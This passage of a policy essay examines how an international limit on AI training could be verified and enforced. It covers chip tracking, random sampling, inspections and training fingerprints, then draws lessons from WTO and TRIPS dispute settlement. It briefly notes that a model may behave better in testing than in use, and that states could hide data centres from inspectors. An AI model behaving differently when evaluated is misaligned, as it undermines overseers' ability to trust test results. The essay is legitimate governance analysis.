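Real runs would need more chips than this, although newer chips use less power for each calculation. A site that draws 160 megawatts needs its own substation and large cooling equipment, and both are visible in satellite pictures. A site that draws 0.16 megawatts needs about four server racks and would fit in an ordinary office building. MIRI's low limit would leave a wide margin of safety, but enforcing it would require knowing where the chips are, because electricity records and satellite pictures could not identify such a small site.

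### Checking the sites a state declares

Tracking would start with manufacturers and importers recording each advanced chip, and states declaring the data centres that house them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares ways to check that the chips are still where they should be. In a video walkthrough, an auditor on a live call tells staff where to point the camera, so they cannot prepare a tour. The paper rates video inspection as relatively established. It also discusses a newer method, random return requests, in which the authority asks an owner at short notice to send back particular chips.

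The authority can detect diverted chips by asking an owner to produce a small random sample. If the owner has diverted a fraction f of its chips and the authority asks for n of them, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of catching an owner, the authority must ask for 59 chips if 5% have been diverted and 299 if 1% have. These sample sizes are nearly the same whether the owner has 100,000 chips or a million. However, 1% of 100,000 chips is 1,000, which could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. Owners would also claim that missing chips had broken, so they would have to hand in broken chips.

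These methods are designed to detect violations, and another body would have to punish the violators. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using the methods first for American export controls, which would show how well they work before an international agreement depended on them. That seems sensible, although Chinese data centre operators are unlikely to welcome checks that were first used to keep chips out of China.

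Inspectors can also visit in person. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, governments could start inspections now, but inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits in the proposals it reviews would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, and nobody can yet carry them out. Under the first START nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow, inspectors stayed at certain sites around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile covered by the treaty. Its successor, New START, relied on periodic visits and data exchanges.

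Knowing where chips are, or even that they are busy, does not reveal whether they are answering customers' questions or training a new model. Researchers have proposed, in rough outline, that each chip record a short digital fingerprint of the model it is working on at random moments. The developer would keep its training code, its data and saved copies of the model from different stages. Inspectors would later choose one stretch of the training, repeat it on their own trusted machines and compare the fingerprint with the recorded one. If the developer had used other data or trained for longer than it declared, the fingerprints should not match.

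Today's chips do not keep such records in a form that a rival state would trust. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists checks on chip use among the methods that first need significant research. Even then, a check could confirm that a chip did the declared work but would reveal nothing about chips that keep no record.

Model evaluations have a similar limit. Testers can measure whether a declared model helps a user write attack code or make a pathogen, but the developer might submit a weaker version than the one it uses. Dong's commentary from Tsinghua University, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, describes tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, which could show whether the tested model is the one in service. Even then, the model may behave better in a test than in use, and a good result would not show that the state had no other models.

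### Finding the sites it does not

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* identifies data centres unknown to the verifiers as the hardest problem. A state could use one to test ideas or to run AI systems that do the research. According to the paper, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies will probably be the most effective means of detection, while automated code review and monitoring of AI use work best on organisations that have declared themselves. It recommends some measures that governments could easily introduce, including staff interviews. Its overall conclusion is uncertain, with reasons for both optimism and pessimism about research restrictions.

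Arms control cases support the emphasis on informants. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines how five agreements dealt with breaches. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union breached it with a large secret weapons programme, which defectors later exposed. The first important defector, the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989. The International Atomic Energy Agency does have inspectors, but they confirmed Iran's secret nuclear work only after an Iranian opposition group revealed it in 2002.

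The Iranian case also shows why inspections remain worthwhile. Without the agency's right to visit, the allegation would have remained unverified, and it came from an opposition group that wanted to overthrow the government. Inspectors can use a tip to decide where to look, then gather evidence to test it. In the EU's case against China, patent owners were the informants, but there was no inspector to obtain the missing documents.

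Staff could report an AI project in the same way, if they had a safe channel to an outside body and protection afterwards. Few governments would protect a citizen who exposed a state secret to a rival, so the agreement would probably have to offer asylum. The method also becomes weaker as AI improves. If AI systems write the code and run the experiments, a project that once needed hundreds of researchers may need a few dozen, leaving fewer people who might report it.

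A state can also stop admitting inspectors to sites it has already declared. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February. Both countries said they would keep to the warhead limits, but the United States could no longer confirm that Russia was doing so. A treaty should specify the consequences of refusing access. Under the draft agreement on the If Anyone Builds It website, a training run can be denied if access to data is inadequate, so secrecy counts against the developer.

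The studies with the most favourable findings address a narrower question. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics and still found that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative advances. Some could be verified with existing hardware, while others would need major investment in new infrastructure. *How to Catch a GPU* considers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections, and does not cover consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. Overall, the research suggests that a limit on very large training runs could become checkable within a few years if governments let inspectors in. There is much weaker evidence that a ban on small runs or on research could be checked.

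### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Companies and governments have good reasons to refuse inspections. An inspector who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up its file, would have the whole model, whereas a chemical inspector cannot carry away a reactor. Training code and data are also valuable, and a detailed map of a data centre would help someone break into it or bomb it.

This objection helped stop an agreement in 2001, when the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because of the risk to companies' proprietary information. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses the same risk through "managed access". During a surprise inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which they choose at random, but it must then satisfy their concerns by other means.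 No state asked for such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well managed access would work after a serious accusation.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* mainly argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. Each step that adds assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and each effort to limit that exposure leaves some doubt. Better AI tools for analysing inspection data detect more violations, but they also let the inspecting state infer more of what it was not supposed to learn. Political opponents at home can use any remaining doubt to demand further checks.

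Cryptography offers a partial solution. Dong argues that it can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. In the fingerprint check, the two states could repeat the training on machines in a sealed room that neither controlled alone, and only a yes or a no would leave the room. Both would have to trust the machines, and a software fault could produce a false "no" and set off a diplomatic crisis. Some companies support the effort. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to back tools that would help pace automated AI development.

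The *If Anyone Builds It* draft relies on more conventional safeguards. Staff of the international agency that approves medium-sized runs would see the training data under supervision, with a log of what they looked at and protection against copying. Article 39 of TRIPS contains a related bargain. A government that requires drug companies to submit secret test data before it approves a medicine must protect the data against unfair commercial use, and may disclose it where necessary to protect the public. Drug regulators have handled such files for decades. But a drug company submits its data to the regulator of a country where it wants to sell, and that country's government is seldom its main competitor. In an agreement between the United States and China, inspectors would work for the main competitor of the side they inspect.

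### Trade agreements that protect source code

Some governments have agreed to limit when they can demand software companies' source code. The Trans-Pacific trade pact that took effect in 2018 bars members from requiring access to the source code of another member's company as a condition of importing, selling or using its software. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The agreement that the United States, Mexico and Canada signed the same year has a similar ban without those limits, and it also covers algorithms expressed in source code. American technology companies wanted such clauses mainly because they feared that China and others would demand their code in exchange for market access.

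The North American agreement makes an exception for regulators and courts, which may require a company to preserve its source code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

Suppose Canada required every seller of a frontier model to let its safety institute read the training code. The clause would protect an American developer, because Canada would be setting a condition for sale. An examination of one named model would probably fit the exception. A standing duty to deposit the code of every model would be harder to defend, because the exception covers a "specific" examination. Inspectors from an international agency would face a further obstacle, because the exception covers only a regulatory body or court "of a Party".

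The clause probably does not cover model weights. Its text does not mention them, and they come from training, whereas source code is written by programmers. A developer might argue that weights express an algorithm, but the definition of an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps fits a program better than a table of numbers. The clause is therefore unlikely to restrict testers who only query a model or examine its weights. It is more likely to restrict checks that need the training code, such as rerunning part of the training.

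American support for source code clauses has weakened. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its backing for one in WTO talks on electronic commerce, saying that Congress needed room to regulate large technology companies. The July 2024 text from those talks contains no such rule. The existing agreements remain, but each protects only foreign companies, so the United States can demand code from OpenAI despite its promises to Mexico. An AI treaty could avoid most of the conflict by having each state inspect its own developers, but other states would then have to trust the results. If the treaty provides for foreign or international inspectors instead, it should state that it prevails over source code clauses between its members. Members would still be bound by their promises to countries outside the treaty.

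## How trade panels decide, and what happened to them

Even if inspectors could see everything they wanted, governments would still disagree about what a treaty requires and whether the facts amount to a breach. The WTO has a procedure for deciding complaints, with fixed stages and time limits, though it is not a "policeman", as Kampf (2016), an official of its secretariat, put it in *Intellectual Property in WTO Dispute Settlement*. Until December 2019, the procedure included an appeal.

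### The stages of a dispute

A government that believes another has broken TRIPS first asks it for consultations. If the talks do not settle the matter within 60 days, the complainant can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, where every WTO member has a seat, for a panel. The accused state can block the first request, but the second succeeds unless every member objects, including the complainant, which has no reason to oppose its own request. This rule, called reverse consensus, also governs the adoption of rulings and permission to retaliate.

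Under the old GATT, a panel needed the agreement of every member, so a losing state could block the ruling against it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *TRIPS in Dispute*, GATT panels issued 136 reports and members adopted only 96.

An accused state still has one chance to delay a panel. The United States used it on 24 November 2026, when it objected to Brazil's request for a panel on extra American tariffs of 25% and 12.5%, which followed two Section 301 investigations (WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026)). If Brazil asks again, the United States cannot stop the panel on its own.

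The two sides then try to agree on panellists, who usually come from neither country. If they fail within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose. The panel reads written arguments, holds hearings and should finish in about six months. Members adopt its report within 60 days unless a party appeals or all members agree to reject it. An appeal covers only points of law and may take up to 90 days. Members then have 30 days to adopt the result. A case should last no more than twelve months from the creation of the panel to the end of an appeal.

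### Eight years over cigarette packets

In 2011 Australia became the first country to pass a law requiring plain packaging for tobacco. Cigarette packs had to be drab brown, with large health warnings, the brand name in a standard typeface and no logos. Five governments complained to the WTO that the law breached TRIPS, among other agreements. Ukraine later dropped its complaint, which left Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia. The table compares the time limits with what happened in Honduras's case, using dates from USTR.

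| Stage | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations, before a panel request | at least 60 days | 194 days |
| Creating the panel | two meetings, usually a month apart | 345 days |
| Choosing panellists | 20 days, then up to 10 for the Director-General | 222 days |
| Panel report | about 6 months | 50 months |
| Appeal | 90 days | 691 days |
| Adopting the appeal report | 30 days | 20 days |

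The WTO case on tobacco plain packaging ran from 4 April 2012 to 29 June 2020. The governments caused some of the early delay, and the panel then had to hear four complaints together. When it began work in 2014, it was expected to finish that year (Managing IP, *WTO panel to issue tobacco plain packaging report by November*). Its 872-page report came out in June 2018.

Australia traded very little tobacco with the complaining countries. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2018), an American advocacy group, cites reports that Philip Morris and British American Tobacco gave Honduras, Ukraine and the Dominican Republic financial and legal support.

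Australia kept its law in force throughout the dispute, because a WTO panel cannot order a state to suspend a measure while it considers the case. Other governments were more cautious. New Zealand introduced a similar bill in 2013 but did not pass it until 2016, partly because of the dispute. The legality of Australia's law under WTO rules was not settled until June 2020 (Mitchell and Samlidis, *The Implications of the WTO Tobacco Plain Packaging Disputes*, 2021).

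### What the panel made of "unjustifiably"

Article 20 of TRIPS forbids states from "unjustifiably" encumbering the use of a trademark with special requirements. Nobody disputed that Australia's ban on logos was a heavy encumbrance, so the panel had to decide whether it was unjustifiable. It considered how far the law restricted trademarks, Australia's reasons for the law, and whether those reasons sufficiently supported the restriction. It held that "unjustifiably" leaves a state some latitude in choosing how to pursue a policy.

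The complainants argued for a stricter test, under which a restriction is unjustifiable if a different measure would have worked as well. They proposed four alternatives, including higher taxes and a higher minimum age for buying cigarettes. The panel answered that alternatives might be relevant but that Article 20 did not require a full comparison, and the Appellate Body agreed.

The evidence was harder to assess, because no country had tried plain packaging when Australia adopted it. Researchers had measured how appealing people found the packs and how well they noticed the warnings, but not smoking itself. The complainants called this a flaw, but the panel replied that experiments on smoking would have been impossible for practical and ethical reasons, and that Australia could rely on indirect measures if there was a sound basis for linking them to smoking (McCabe Centre, an Australian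 institute for law and cancer). The panel also considered about three years of data after the law took effect. The decline in smoking had sped up, although the panel could not separate the effect of the packs from that of the larger warnings introduced with them.

This reasoning would help a government that restricted an AI model based on safety tests, which also measure warning signs of a harm that nobody wants to observe directly. But Australia's policy had the support of dozens of studies, independent reviews of those studies, and a World Health Organization treaty with about 180 parties. In Intellectual Property Watch's *WTO Panel On Australia’s Tobacco Plain Packaging*, the trade lawyer Tania Voon cautioned that the ruling depended heavily on these facts. A state that acted on a few months of AI evaluations would have much less evidence to show a panel.

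### How many cases, and who complied

WTO members have filed 45 requests for consultations that cite TRIPS since January 1996, according to Wolters Kluwer. Seventeen led to decisions, and most of the others were settled or went no further. The United States brought 18 of the 45 and the European Union 11. The EU was also the most frequent target, with seven complaints against it, followed by China with six.

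*The TRIPS Agreement and WTO Dispute Settlement* (Van den Bossche, 2020) describes the cases filed up to 2019 more fully. Van den Bossche chaired the Appellate Body and firmly defends it, but the figures are easy to check. About 45% of TRIPS disputes never went beyond consultations, compared with 20% of all WTO disputes. Many TRIPS duties are precise, so a state that had plainly broken one often changed its law once another government complained. In the first case, in February 1996, the United States objected that Japan gave too little protection to old sound recordings. Japan extended the protection, and the two sides settled within a year.

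Developing countries had feared many complaints from rich ones, but only 13 of the 41 disputes that Van den Bossche counted were against them. The total was small partly because rights owners care most about piracy by private firms, and a government can complain only about what another government does. WTO rulings also apply only to the future, so a state that loses has to change its law but owes nothing for the losses it has already caused.

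Compliance with TRIPS rulings was good, and India, Canada, the EU and China all changed laws after losing cases. Van den Bossche counted two lasting failures, and the United States was the losing party in both. One concerned the exemption for music in bars, and the other concerned a 1998 American law that denies protection to trademarks, such as the Havana Club rum brand, that are linked to businesses Cuba confiscated. The high overall rate of compliance is therefore weak reassurance for an AI agreement, in which the United States would be one of the two parties that mattered most.

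### The veto over judges

The Appellate Body was designed to have seven judges serving four-year terms, with three hearing each appeal. The WTO agreements removed the losing state's veto over rulings but let any member veto the appointment of judges.

Before 2017, the United States had used this veto to stop the reappointment of individual judges. From the summer of 2017 it blocked every appointment. It accused the Appellate Body of creating obligations that governments had never accepted, treating its past rulings as binding precedents and ignoring the 90-day limit. The last complaint had some basis, since the Appellate Body took 691 days to decide the plain packaging appeal without asking the parties to agree to an extension. But the block had left it short of judges for most of that time.

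In October 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, produced a compromise text that would have enforced the 90-day limit unless the parties agreed otherwise. It also stated that rulings do not create precedent. The United States rejected most of it on the day he submitted it, saying that it did not explain what would happen if judges ignored the limits again. On 11 December 2019 the number of judges fell to one. The departing judges were allowed to finish three pending appeals, the last of which was the plain packaging case.

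Intellectual property did not cause the breakdown. Van den Bossche found that, as of mid-2020, none of the United States' objections concerned a TRIPS ruling. In his view, its main grievance was with rulings that limited its ability to protect American industry from imports. When states use one tribunal for many subjects, as they do under the WTO, a quarrel over one subject can shut it down for all of them.

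The United States blocked the selection of Appellate Body judges for the hundredth time in September 2026 (Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). On 24 November, Colombia introduced the selection proposal for the 102nd time on behalf of 132 members. The United States refused again, citing the 56 examples of overreach it had identified from 2000 to 2019. Its objection may go beyond the Appellate Body's conduct. In June 2020 Robert Lighthizer, then the US Trade Representative, reportedly told Congress that the old, non-binding GATT system had been better.

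### Appeals that nobody can hear

Panels still decide cases, but a state that loses can appeal to a tribunal with no judges. Members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so the report never becomes binding. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void".

Saudi Arabia blocked a ruling in a TRIPS case by appealing it. Qatar had complained about beoutQ, a pirate service that broadcast a Qatari sports channel's matches, and in June 2020 a panel found that Saudi Arabia should have applied criminal procedures to it. Saudi Arabia appealed the following month. The appeal was still pending when the two governments, which had restored relations, ended the case in 2022. The ruling may have helped Qatar in the negotiations, but it created no obligation.

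Under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), in force since April 2020, some WTO members promise not to appeal disputes with one another to the defunct Appellate Body. Instead, three arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten hear the appeal. The arbitrators have kept to the time limit, taking 90 days in the EU's case over Chinese court orders.

After Vietnam joined in October 2025, the arrangement covered 58 WTO members and 59.5% of world trade (Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025)). Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants, including China, Japan and Brazil, which makes 61 members if the EU's 27 countries count separately. The United Kingdom joined in 2025 because it saw no immediate prospect of ending the deadlock (International Economic Law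 and Policy Blog's *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025)). The United States and India have stayed out, and in 2020 the United States called the arrangement an "ersatz" Appellate Body.

Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain closed for years and hope that the MPIA will eventually serve every WTO member. The United States is moving away from panels. Its 2025 deal with Malaysia has none and, Abbott notes, leaves each side free to impose tariffs to protect its economic or national security. Its 2020 trade agreement with China provides only for diplomacy to resolve disputes. WTO members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final, which would end appeals into the void but leave panels' mistakes uncorrected.

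### Complaints without a breach

The WTO also allows a government to complain about a measure that breaks no rule. Suppose a country cuts its tariff on photographic film as promised, then arranges its wholesale market so that foreign film still does not sell. Its trading partners have lost the benefit they negotiated for, and they can ask for compensation through a non-violation complaint. The United States brought such a case against Japan over film and lost in 1998, because it could not prove that the Japanese measures had upset the balance of competition.

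TRIPS negotiators could not agree on whether to allow these complaints about intellectual property, so Article 64 excluded them for five years while the TRIPS Council studied the matter. Ministers then repeatedly agreed not to bring any. That moratorium lapsed on 30 March 2026, when a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended without renewing it.

WTO members disagree about whether these complaints are now available. Most, including the EU, Japan and nearly all developing countries, have maintained that they remain unavailable until ministers agree by consensus on their scope and procedure, which ministers have never done. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, adds that TRIPS sets minimum standards and grants no market access, so a panel would have to guess what benefit a state could reasonably expect. The United States and Switzerland argue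 that Article 64 applies the ordinary WTO dispute rules to TRIPS and only suspended the part allowing these complaints, so now that the suspension is over, a panel can work out the details in a particular case.

The text supports the American and Swiss reading more than the South Centre acknowledges. Article 64 requires consensus "to extend the period" of exclusion, which would be strange if the exclusion continued anyway. But most members have said for more than two decades that the complaints do not apply, and the clause requiring a study of their "scope" suggests that negotiators had not yet accepted them. A panel could adopt either reading. A losing state outside the MPIA could then block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. A dispute between two MPIA participants could reach a final ruling, and Switzerland is a participant.

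Colombia worries most about medicine prices. A government that caps the price of a patented drug respects the patent but reduces what the owner earns. *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium*, on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, argues that a non-violation complaint against a price cap is unlikely to succeed, since the complainant must show that it could not reasonably have anticipated the measure, and price controls are common. It also points out that the United States has filed no WTO complaints since 2019. The South Centre is more concerned about the threat of complaints, because a poor country might drop a lawful health policy to avoid the cost of defending it.

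In an AI treaty, a clause of this kind would probably not protect a compute threshold against better algorithms. A state that used much better algorithms to train a model just below the threshold would break no rule and still defeat the purpose of the limit. Everyone expects algorithms to improve, so no government could claim that it had not anticipated this, which is the same problem a complaint about price controls faces. Lowering the threshold regularly would protect the limit better.

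### Whether the rules need the tribunal

Abbott argued in 2025 that TRIPS will outlast the WTO's ability to enforce it. He described national intellectual property laws as "sticky" because changing them is complicated and affects many interests. New trade agreements also copy TRIPS standards, and even the American deal with Malaysia uses the TRIPS definition of intellectual property. Abbott compares these shared rules to a common law of commerce, which traders follow because everyone expects them to. He notes that governments sent the TRIPS Council 116 notifications of laws in 2024, five years after appeals stopped.

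The years since 2019 are a rough test of this thesis, and it has mostly held up. No large economy has stopped granting patents on medicines. The clearest exception is Russia, which in March 2022 set the compensation for using patents without consent at zero if the owner came from an "unfriendly" country. TRIPS requires adequate payment, but no government brought a WTO case. Abbott himself can imagine the United States cancelling Chinese-owned patents on security grounds, though he thinks fear of the same treatment in China would discourage it. The standards seem to survive in ordinary commerce and to be most at risk during political conflict, when an AI agreement would matter most.

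Timing also limits what his argument can prove. Most countries wrote their TRIPS laws between 1995 and 2005, when panels and the Appellate Body were working and refusing to comply could lead to trade penalties. The tribunal may have been unnecessary after 2019 because it had been available for the previous 25 years.

In every country with patent laws, drug companies, inventors and patent lawyers would also fight a repeal. The companies that an AI licensing law restricts, however, would be the most likely to want it repealed. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI reporting on his first day back in office, although an executive order is much easier to undo than a statute. Auditors and safety institutes might come to depend on an AI law and defend it, but they have far less money than the developers. An AI agreement would therefore rely more on its tribunal than TRIPS does.

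### What panels could do about AI

The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) offers WTO dispute settlement as one of several models for AI, alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency and the bodies that deal with climate science and public health. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work. They credit the WTO with binding arbitration and efficient, fair trade, and suggest that AI needs transparent, impartial and enforceable dispute procedures. The passage does not mention that the Appellate Body had by then been closed for nearly six years.

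Part of the trade panel system would work well for AI. A treaty that limits "training runs" will need someone to decide whether two runs that share data count as one, or whether training a small model on a large one's answers counts at all. Panels have settled similar questions about TRIPS, and their published reasons help governments that were not involved in the case. An AI panel could do the same, and because later cases would follow its reading, states would have fewer loopholes to try.

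A panel can also clear a state that others have wrongly accused. Australia won a ruling that its law was justified, which made it easier for other countries to pass similar laws. Under an AI treaty, a false accusation based on a satellite picture or an informant could lead a rival to abandon the agreement, and a credible finding that no violation had occurred might prevent that. The panel would need better evidence than WTO panels usually get. In a 1999 case about Canadian aircraft subsidies, the Appellate Body held that a panel may draw conclusions against a government that refuses to hand over information. Drafters could write that power into an AI treaty, so that a state could not win by keeping inspectors out.

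Panels are much too slow to stop a training run. The first two rows below assume Nvidia H100 chips working at full speed.

| Event | Duration |
|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips | 12 days |
| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 12,000 chips | about 100 days |
| WTO consultations before a panel request | 60 days |
| WTO panel and appeal, if on time | 12 months |
| Honduras's case against Australia | 8 years and 3 months |

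A case that met every deadline would take at least 14 months. If algorithms keep improving at the rates reported in *The Closing Window*, a developer could by then repeat the disputed training run with somewhere between less than 1% and 28% of the original compute. WTO rules have a faster track for urgent cases, such as those about perishable goods, but panels on that track aim to report within three months, which is longer than many training runs take.

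The ruling might also change nothing. WTO remedies apply only to future conduct, so a state complies by withdrawing the offending law. If the violation were a finished training run, there would be no law to withdraw, and the state would still have the model. An AI treaty would have to let the panel order the deletion of a model or its transfer to a monitored site, which no trade panel has had to consider.

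Other international courts can issue interim orders. The International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine 18 days after Ukraine filed its case in February 2022. An AI tribunal with the same power could in theory halt a large run partway through. However, Russia ignored the order, and a tribunal that acted within days would have very little evidence. A more workable arrangement would let inspectors pause a run for a short, fixed time and have the panel decide later whether the pause was justified. If it wasn't, the developer would have lost some weeks, and the treaty could provide for compensation.

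The drafters could also avoid the weakness that closed the Appellate Body. When the parties to a WTO dispute cannot agree on panellists, the Director-General chooses them, but no such rule applied to the appeal judges. Judges of the International Court of Justice stay in office until they are replaced, so a veto on new appointments would not leave the court without judges. Either rule would have stopped one government from shutting down appeals merely by refusing to agree to appointments, though that government could still have left the WTO or ignored the rulings.

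The United States seems unlikely to accept any binding tribunal. China belongs to the MPIA and has largely lost an appeal under it, while the United States has spent nine years blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body and signs trade deals without panels. In an agreement with China, the United States would probably prefer a small council in which it had a veto, as in MIRI's 2025 draft. Such a council could act quickly when both governments agreed, but it could not clear an accused state unless its accuser voted to acquit.

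## Penalties when a state ignores a ruling

When a state loses a WTO case, the panel recommends that it bring its law into line with the treaty, but only the state's own government or parliament can change the law. If they do nothing, the winner can negotiate compensation or ask for permission to retaliate. Retaliation usually means higher tariffs, but a few governments have threatened to stop protecting foreign patents and copyrights instead.

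### From ruling to retaliation

A losing state that cannot comply at once gets a "reasonable period of time" to do so. Under WTO Center's *The legal text of WTO dispute settlement*, the two sides have 45 days to agree on the length of this period. If they don't agree, an arbitrator decides within 90 days of the ruling's adoption. The guideline for arbitrators is that the period should not exceed 15 months.

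If the period runs out, the two sides discuss compensation, which usually means lower tariffs on other goods. Neither side has to accept an offer. After 20 days without a deal, the winner can ask the Dispute Settlement Body for permission to suspend some of its own obligations towards the loser. The reverse consensus rule prevents the loser from blocking this, but the loser can ask arbitrators to check the amount. WTO rules require the retaliation to be "equivalent" to the harm and to end when the loser complies.

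WTO rulings apply only to the future, so harm counts only from the end of the reasonable period for compliance, and a state that repeals its law on the last permitted day owes nothing. Grossman and Mavroidis point out in *US – Section 110(5) Copyright Act* that the WTO's dispute rules contain nothing on punitive or retroactive compensation. In 2000 one panel did require Australia to recover a past subsidy from a leather company, but many WTO members objected and no later panel has followed it.

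### Putting a price on free music in bars

In July 2001, with Congress making no move to change the exemption for bars and shops at issue in the music case of 2000, the United States and the EU asked arbitrators to value the yearly loss to European songwriters and publishers. The EU claimed $25,486,974, more than 34 times the top of the American estimate of $446,000 to $733,000.

The EU had assumed that every exempt business playing broadcast music would otherwise buy a licence. The United States replied, much as it had before the panel, that the collecting societies had never found it worthwhile to pursue all of them. Grossman and Mavroidis report that fewer than 20% of American restaurants had held licences before the 1998 law, although almost three-quarters played music. The arbitrators largely accepted the American approach and counted only the income that European owners could reasonably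 have expected.

In the WTO award *United States – Section 110(5) of the US Copyright Act* (2001), the arbitrators started with what the two largest American royalty-collecting societies paid European rights holders in 1996–1998. They then subtracted income from concerts, broadcasters, airlines and other users that the exemption did not cover, which left the first figure below.

| Step | Result |
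|---|---|
| European income from radio and television music in bars, restaurants and shops | $1.55 million a year |
| Share from businesses that the 1998 law exempted | 58.5% |
| Loss at 1997 levels | $0.91 million a year |
| Growth of the US economy to mid-2001 | about 21% |
| Final award | $1.1 million a year |

The arbitrators estimated much of this. For example, they assumed that bars, restaurants and shops paid half of the "general" licence fees, because the United States suggested it and the EU did not object. They asked the two societies for better data. One of them, BMI, at first wanted its lawyers to check any public document before release. The arbitrators refused, and both societies' later answers came too late to use. The arbitrators also left out losses they could not measure, such as those from bars switching from recorded music to free radio, because too high a figure could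 have made later retaliation "punitive".

Arbitrators often award much less than the complainant claims. Third World Network reports that in a 2025 case over American duties on Spanish olives, arbitrators set the EU's loss at $13.64 million a year, when the EU had asked for about $30 million.

In January 2002 the EU sought permission to retaliate by charging American copyright owners a special fee when they asked European customs officers to stop pirated goods. The United States objected, and the two sides put the request on hold while they negotiated. According to USTR, the United States agreed in June 2003 to pay a lump sum of $3.3 million, three years' worth of the award. The money went into a fund for campaigns and anti-piracy work for music copyright owners, and the arrangement ended on 21 December 2004.

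The payment covered three of the almost 28 years the exemption has been in force, and the United States has paid nothing since. Congress has never amended the exemption. USTR still lists the case as pending, and the United States was still filing status reports on its progress at the WTO in May 2023.

PMP's *Economic research into losses incurred by European copyright holders* (2016), which European authors' societies paid for, estimated the loss for 2015 at about $44 million for Europeans and $109 million for Americans. These figures are probably too high because they are based on the fees that exempt businesses would have owed, a method much like the one the arbitrators had rejected. Even so, American songwriters were losing far more than Europeans and had not persuaded Congress to act against the restaurant owners, so a bill of $1.1 million a year from Europe was unlikely to persuade it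 either.

The United States' reputation has suffered slightly. At a WTO meeting in March 2018, days after the United States had filed a new intellectual property case against China, China criticised it for ignoring the music ruling for nearly 20 years (IP-Watch, 2018).

### Havana Club

The other American case that stayed unresolved for decades concerns Havana Club rum. In 1960 Cuba seized the distillery of the Arechabala family, which made the rum. A Cuban state company later registered the name in the United States, and since 1993 it has worked with the French drinks company Pernod Ricard. Bacardi, which also lost its Cuban property, bought the family's claim and sells its own Havana Club in the United States. In 1998 Congress passed Section 211, which stopped courts from enforcing trademarks connected with businesses that Cuba had confiscated, unless the original owner agreed.

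Early in 2002 the Appellate Body ruled that the United States could refuse to recognise such trademarks but could not treat foreign claimants worse than American ones. The United States repeatedly obtained extensions of its deadline to comply. When the last extension ended in June 2005, the EU agreed not to seek retaliation for the time being but kept the right to do so later, and nobody ever calculated the loss.

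In December 2024 President Biden signed the No Stolen Trademarks Honored in America Act, which applies the ban to American claimants too. This appears to end the discrimination, almost 23 years after the ruling. The act does not help Pernod Ricard, because it also stops the US Patent and Trademark Office from recognising such marks.

### Retaliating against patents and copyrights

Tariffs are a poor way for a small country to retaliate, because they raise prices for its own consumers and a large exporter hardly notices the lost sales. Suspending copyright or patent protection makes goods cheaper at home and hurts companies that have influence with their own governments. Using intellectual property to answer a breach in another field, such as goods, is a form of cross-retaliation, which WTO rules allow only as a last resort. The winning country must first consider retaliating in the sector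 where the breach occurred, and then in other sectors under the same agreement. It can turn to another agreement if those options would be impracticable or ineffective and the circumstances are serious enough.

| | Ecuador against the EU | Antigua and Barbuda against the United States | Brazil against the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | import rules favouring bananas from former colonies | ban on foreign online gambling | cotton subsidies and export credit guarantees |
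| Claimed per year | $450 million | $3.4 billion | about $2.5 billion |
| Authorised per year | $201.6 million (2000) | $21 million (2007) | $147.3 million plus a sum that varied with the guarantees (2009) |
| Retaliation carried out | none | none | none |
| Result | better market access in 2001, lower tariffs agreed in 2009 | no settlement | payments of nearly $800 million |

Ecuador was the first country to win permission to retaliate by suspending intellectual property protection, in a dispute with the EU over banana imports. It accounted for less than 0.1% of world trade in goods, and the EU for about a fifth. The arbitrators told Ecuador to use tariffs on consumer goods and limits on wholesale services first, and to make up the rest by suspending protection for sound recordings, industrial designs and geographical names. They also warned that other countries could still treat the resulting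 copies as infringing, so Ecuador could not count on exporting them. Ecuador used none of these powers and settled in 2001 in return for a new import system that gave its bananas more access to the EU market. It is hard to say how much Ecuador's threat contributed to the settlement, because the United States had already imposed $191 million a year in tariffs on the EU over the same banana rules.

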